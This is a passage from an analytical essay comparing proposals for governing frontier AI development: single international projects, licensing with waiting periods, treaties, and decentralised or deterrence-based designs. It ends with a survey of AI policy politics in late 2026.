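Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs before working out the controls. The American sequence required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors while America was still armed, and the Soviet sequence required America to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was secretly building a bomb. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

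This case is much closer to AI than the fall of Rome is, because it involved a deliberate choice, a few governments and a deadline of a few years. It also shows why a country that is behind may refuse to join. Stalin had spies inside the Manhattan Project and expected to catch up, so he had little reason to accept an arrangement that would have left only the Americans knowing how to make a bomb. China's AI developers are months behind their American rivals, and its government might reason the same way.

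The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to disarm other countries, although a few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. Being the only country with the bomb did not give it a decisive lead. A superintelligent AI might offer more ways to use such a monopoly, and might work faster.

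Part of Baruch's method could work for AI. Large data centres, like uranium plants, are hard to hide, so a rule that only one body may run the biggest training runs would be easier to check than a rule about what each run is for. But a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied, so control over the data centres would not recover a model that had already leaked.

The plan failed, so it provides no evidence about whether a single authority would have been safe. The divided nuclear world that followed has avoided nuclear war so far, but counting this in favour of division would again be selecting on the outcome, since a world that had fought such a war would have fewer historians left to study it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above, and another officer on board talked him out of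 it.

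## Which arrangements lie between one project and open competition?

The Baruch Plan would have had one international body both make the rules for dangerous atomic work and do that work itself. Governments later settled for rules alone, and since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected reactors and fuel plants that countries build and run themselves. Proposals for frontier AI divide along similar lines. Some would put all development in one organisation, others would bind many developers to one set of rules, and a few would do without a common authority.

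### One set of rules or one builder?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, covers only the rules for AI and draws lessons from older international bodies. A central body carries more political weight than a dozen small ones, and governments need to attend only one set of meetings. But it takes years to set up, is hard to change, and usually has to choose between strict rules and many members. A patchwork of bodies allows *forum shopping*, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them. This can weaken the rules, but it can also let a good idea move forward elsewhere when one body is deadlocked. The three concluded that the outcome depends on the design, and that being locked into a bad central institution might be worse than the patchwork.

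Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefer the patchwork. Their model is the internet, where many loosely connected groups maintain standards without a central governing body. If one group fails, others carry on, and several can try different approaches at once. This is a good argument for technical standards, where duplication does little harm, but a weaker one for limits on dangerous training, because a limit fails if a developer can move to even one country that has not adopted it.

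Neither argument settles who should build AI. Boeing and Airbus compete under safety standards that most of the world shares, but each country's regulator decides which aircraft may fly there. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China grounded the model two days before the United States did. The American regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing. Having more than one regulator helped to correct that mistake, which common standards had not prevented.

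### A coalition with a monopoly

The most detailed proposal for a single project is William MacAskill's plan of January 2026, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that chipmaking depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

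Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). They would also have to accept oversight to verify that those models could not do much AI research. The project could move the threshold as the technology changed.

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be for countries in good standing, which are those that have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked a member. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies' shares would carry no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what values the AI may follow and when to deploy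 it, would need a two-thirds majority.

The non-voting shares create a problem. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the American share of the votes would be

$$\frac{52}{100 - 23} \approx 0.675$$

which is just over two-thirds. The United States could then take the major decisions alone too. The plan's summary guards against this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, so that at least five other founders would have to agree. The draft treaty leaves that condition out. Starting a new training run is not on the list of major decisions either, although every run would have to follow a safety policy that two-thirds had approved.

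Physical controls might restrain the largest member better than votes would. Under one proposal, half the computers would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. MacAskill suspects the United States would refuse this, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

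The founders would also hold the model's weights in encrypted pieces, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets one point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the secret. One member alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve with more bends raises the number of members who have to cooperate. This protects a stored model well, but to run the model, somebody has to reassemble the pieces on computers, and whoever controls those computers can use it.

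Members would have to replace the interim treaty with permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The draft has no withdrawal clause, and under general treaty law a state usually cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it. In practice, a dissatisfied member would have to rely on its switches or its chip factories.

MacAskill wants the monopoly mainly for the breathing space it would give at the most dangerous stage. He has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it, because he now gives more weight to the possibility that the intelligence explosion will be fairly muted, or that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would make the breathing space less valuable. He also thinks the United States is most likely to join if its leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they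 probably won't expect one.

### A worldwide monopoly, or a shared laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a stricter monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. Members would jointly fund the consortium and share its benefits. The paper presents MAGIC as groundwork for long-term regulation, so unlike MacAskill's proposal, it has no expiry date. The paper leaves open how to enforce the ban or persuade governments to accept it.

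A project under the United Nations could have the same monopoly with a broader membership. If the Security Council supervised it, any of the council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, could block a decision. That veto would make it hard for either country to take control of the project. But either could also use it to protect a dangerous training run it wanted, unless the rules required a vote to continue a run instead of a vote to stop one.

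CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, never had a monopoly, though people often call for a "CERN for AI" as if it would be one. From the mid-1980s until 2009, the world's most powerful collider was at Fermilab, near Chicago. Each CERN member has one vote on its council and can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. An AI laboratory on this model would add a public developer to the private ones without restraining them. It could give academics and smaller countries access to strong models, but if it published everything, as CERN's founding agreement requires, it would also help everyone else in the race.

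### Many builders under one law

Amodei's November outline would leave the companies separate and give the government power over what they build. A government agency, or a tester it licenses, would examine frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the combined powers as close to a licence to train. A company could opt out only by leaving the country, but its employees could move to a rival, and a legislature could repeal the law.

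The newest element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. A fixed wait slows an intelligence explosion far more than it slows ordinary progress, provided that companies can't avoid it by releasing many small improvements. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build the next, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50 percent longer. If AI does most of the research and the cycle has shrunk to 30 days, the same wait makes it four times as long.

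Even without that loophole, the delay might be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support the idea but want a longer wait. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not years ahead of China, so they think this probably requires an international agreement.

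The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei about what to measure. He prefers to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, partly because this rewards a company for making its models safer. The project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is crude, since it restrains careful and careless companies alike, but an inspector can check it without judging whether a model is safe, which nobody can yet do reliably.

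Amodei wants the national law to be a minimum that American states may exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports a passage in which Amodei adds that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Courts and state legislatures would then be further checks on the companies and the agency, much as China's regulator was a check on America's.

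The same design could operate internationally, with one treaty binding developers in many countries, but members might leave easily. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a state withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Dividing power on purpose

Supporters of polycentric control want to make a world of many developers safer without putting anyone in charge of it. Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on technology for this purpose, argues that people have examined the dangers of many powerful AI systems far more closely than the dangers of one. She does not claim that polycentric control is certain to be better.

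She offers a list of tools instead of a treaty. One is software that isolates its parts, so that an intruder who breaks into one part gets only the few permissions that part needed. The operating-system core seL4 has a mathematical proof that its parts are isolated in this way. Another tool is a personal AI that negotiates for its owner. If two such systems could read each other's code, each could check that the other would keep a promise, and rivals might then agree to slow down without a government to enforce it. That would deal directly with the race to the bottom, but only if the leading developers used systems that others could inspect, and today they keep their models secret. Foresight's grants of $3 million to $5 million a year are also tiny compared with what those developers spend.

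Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Balance of power* (2025) that large organisations used to be inefficient and leak knowledge, which kept any one of them from taking over. Automation now reduces the inefficiency, and products that customers can use but not copy reduce the leaks. He wants governments to make knowledge spread, for example by banning agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. This would restore some of the copying that kept European states evenly matched. It would also spread dangerous knowledge, so he wants heavy investment in defences such as secure software and protection against pandemics.

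In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposes a way to stop everyone at once. Large AI chips would work only if they received new digital signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could allow all the chips to run or none of them, but could not favour one company or country. He imagines using this to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. The scheme would put all developers under the same rules without merging their projects. However, any one of the three bodies could cause an economic disaster by withholding its signature, and somebody would have to make sure that no chips without the lock existed.

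The third polycentric design relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Each government decides for itself, anyone may build as long as rivals do not feel threatened, and the arrangement ends when some state becomes able to protect its project or strike first.

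The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the timing is different. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, because submarines and hardened silos let it strike back. A state facing a rival's superintelligence would have to act before the system was finished, on the basis of uncertain intelligence about how close it was. A better training method is much harder to detect than the data centre where it is used. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states agree on which acts of sabotage to expect and build data centres away from cities. These measures would make sabotage less likely to lead to war, but states would still have to judge when to act.

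### Five tests

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Containing failure" means whether others could limit the damage from a fault in one developer's AI. No arrangement in the table would contain an engineered pandemic once it had started.

| Arrangement | Restrains racing | Contains failure | Leaves room for dissent | Resists a seizure of power | Can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition monopoly | Good among members, uncertain with China | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
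| Worldwide monopoly (MAGIC or UN) | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| CERN-like laboratory | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Competition under national law | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Competition under a treaty | Good, if states can verify it | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Decentralised defence (Duettmann, Buterin) | Poor | Fair | Good | Good at today's pace, poor in an intelligence explosion | Poor |
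| Mutual deterrence | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |

**Racing.** A coalition ends the race among its members but could intensify the one with China. MacAskill would invite China to join, though as a minor shareholder in a project with a US majority. National law rates lower than a treaty because it does not bind foreign rivals. Within one country, it might work as well as a merger, as it did in Gan's model of racing labs. Deterrence discourages a visible bid for dominance, but it permits a steady race that stops short of one and rewards whoever hides progress best.

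**Failure.** Nearly every arrangement gets the same rating, for opposite reasons. A monopoly can shut down all its computers at once, while a company cannot shut down a rival's. But a monopoly has no outside developer to notice a fault or help if the shutdown fails. Several developers can check one another, but their models share many errors. Deterrence gets a lower rating because governments that expect sabotage will keep their projects secret, and because an accident could look like an attack. Buterin's chip lock does not exist, but it would considerably improve the rating for decentralised defence.

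**Dissent.** In a coalition, a scientist who fell out with one government might find protection in another member country, but would have no other frontier project to join. Under a worldwide monopoly, even that protection would depend on a member state's willingness to defy the consortium. A treaty on training leaves people more choice, because they can change employers and still publish criticism. The rating assumes the treaty does not also restrict what they publish.

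**Seizure of power.** This column is the most contested. A coalition's members can check one another only while they need one another, and a government with a majority of the votes and the strongest army might stop needing the rest. Under national law, a president who can block any training run could use that power to help a loyal company. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent this, though the procedure would be only as independent as the agency running it. A treaty body with inspectors but no AI of its own is safer in this respect because it lacks the means to seize power. Decentralised defence works best when many developers stay close in capability, which an intelligence explosion could prevent.

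Arrangements based on laws or treaties score well on reversibility because governments can repeal a law or leave a treaty, but the ease of leaving also makes their restraint on racing less reliable. MacAskill's coalition has an expiry date, which helps somewhat even without a right to withdraw. MAGIC has no comparable date. Decentralised defence rates poorly, even though it creates no authority to remove, because nobody can recall models and methods once they have spread. A society that regretted the choice would have few ways to undo it.

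### Where the politics stood in December 2026

Nobody has adopted any of these arrangements in full. On 12 September the heads of the four largest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026). Seventeen days later Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits, which President Trump called morally binding, as Mascellino reports.

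International agreement has been even more limited. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading countries cannot restrain the race between them, though shared warnings could still help the companies that signed.

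Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He was calling for common rules, not a UN laboratory. A year is very little time for a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate in detail and almost two more to come into force, even though both superpowers wanted it.

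The companies returned to the subject on 30 November, when Amodei published his outline and announced Anthropic's training delay. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh reports that OpenAI's leaders named no enforcer in their essay, and that the company disclosed a pause in September in training its most capable models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws.

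David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a dominant company would shape the rules to keep competitors out. He argued, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses making many small custom models could not afford them.

Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier AI, and he warned that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The arithmetic supports him. If everyone's training runs grow fourfold a year, a company that uses a hundredth of the leader's computing power will reach the leader's present level in a little over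 three years. A fixed threshold at that level would then cover the company even if it was still a hundredfold behind the leader. Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, as MacAskill's treaty allows, so his objection is a reason to change the threshold rather than reject the law. Sacks himself acknowledged that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

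Other critics also think Anthropic should not write the rules, but they want the rules to be strict. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but asks why the company winning the race should help decide its pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

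Anthropic would probably gain from rules that are expensive to follow, since it can afford them. But some of Amodei's provisions would work against the company. He would let the government stop Anthropic's training and keep the company open to lawsuits, and the waiting period would most affect whichever company had the strongest model, giving competitors time to catch up. The details will matter more than his motives, and they are still missing, including who would run the agency and how a company could appeal its decisions.

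Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Parekh reports that their senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. State legislatures don't need his signature, and California and New York already have laws on frontier AI. Amodei wants both to serve as templates for stronger ones.
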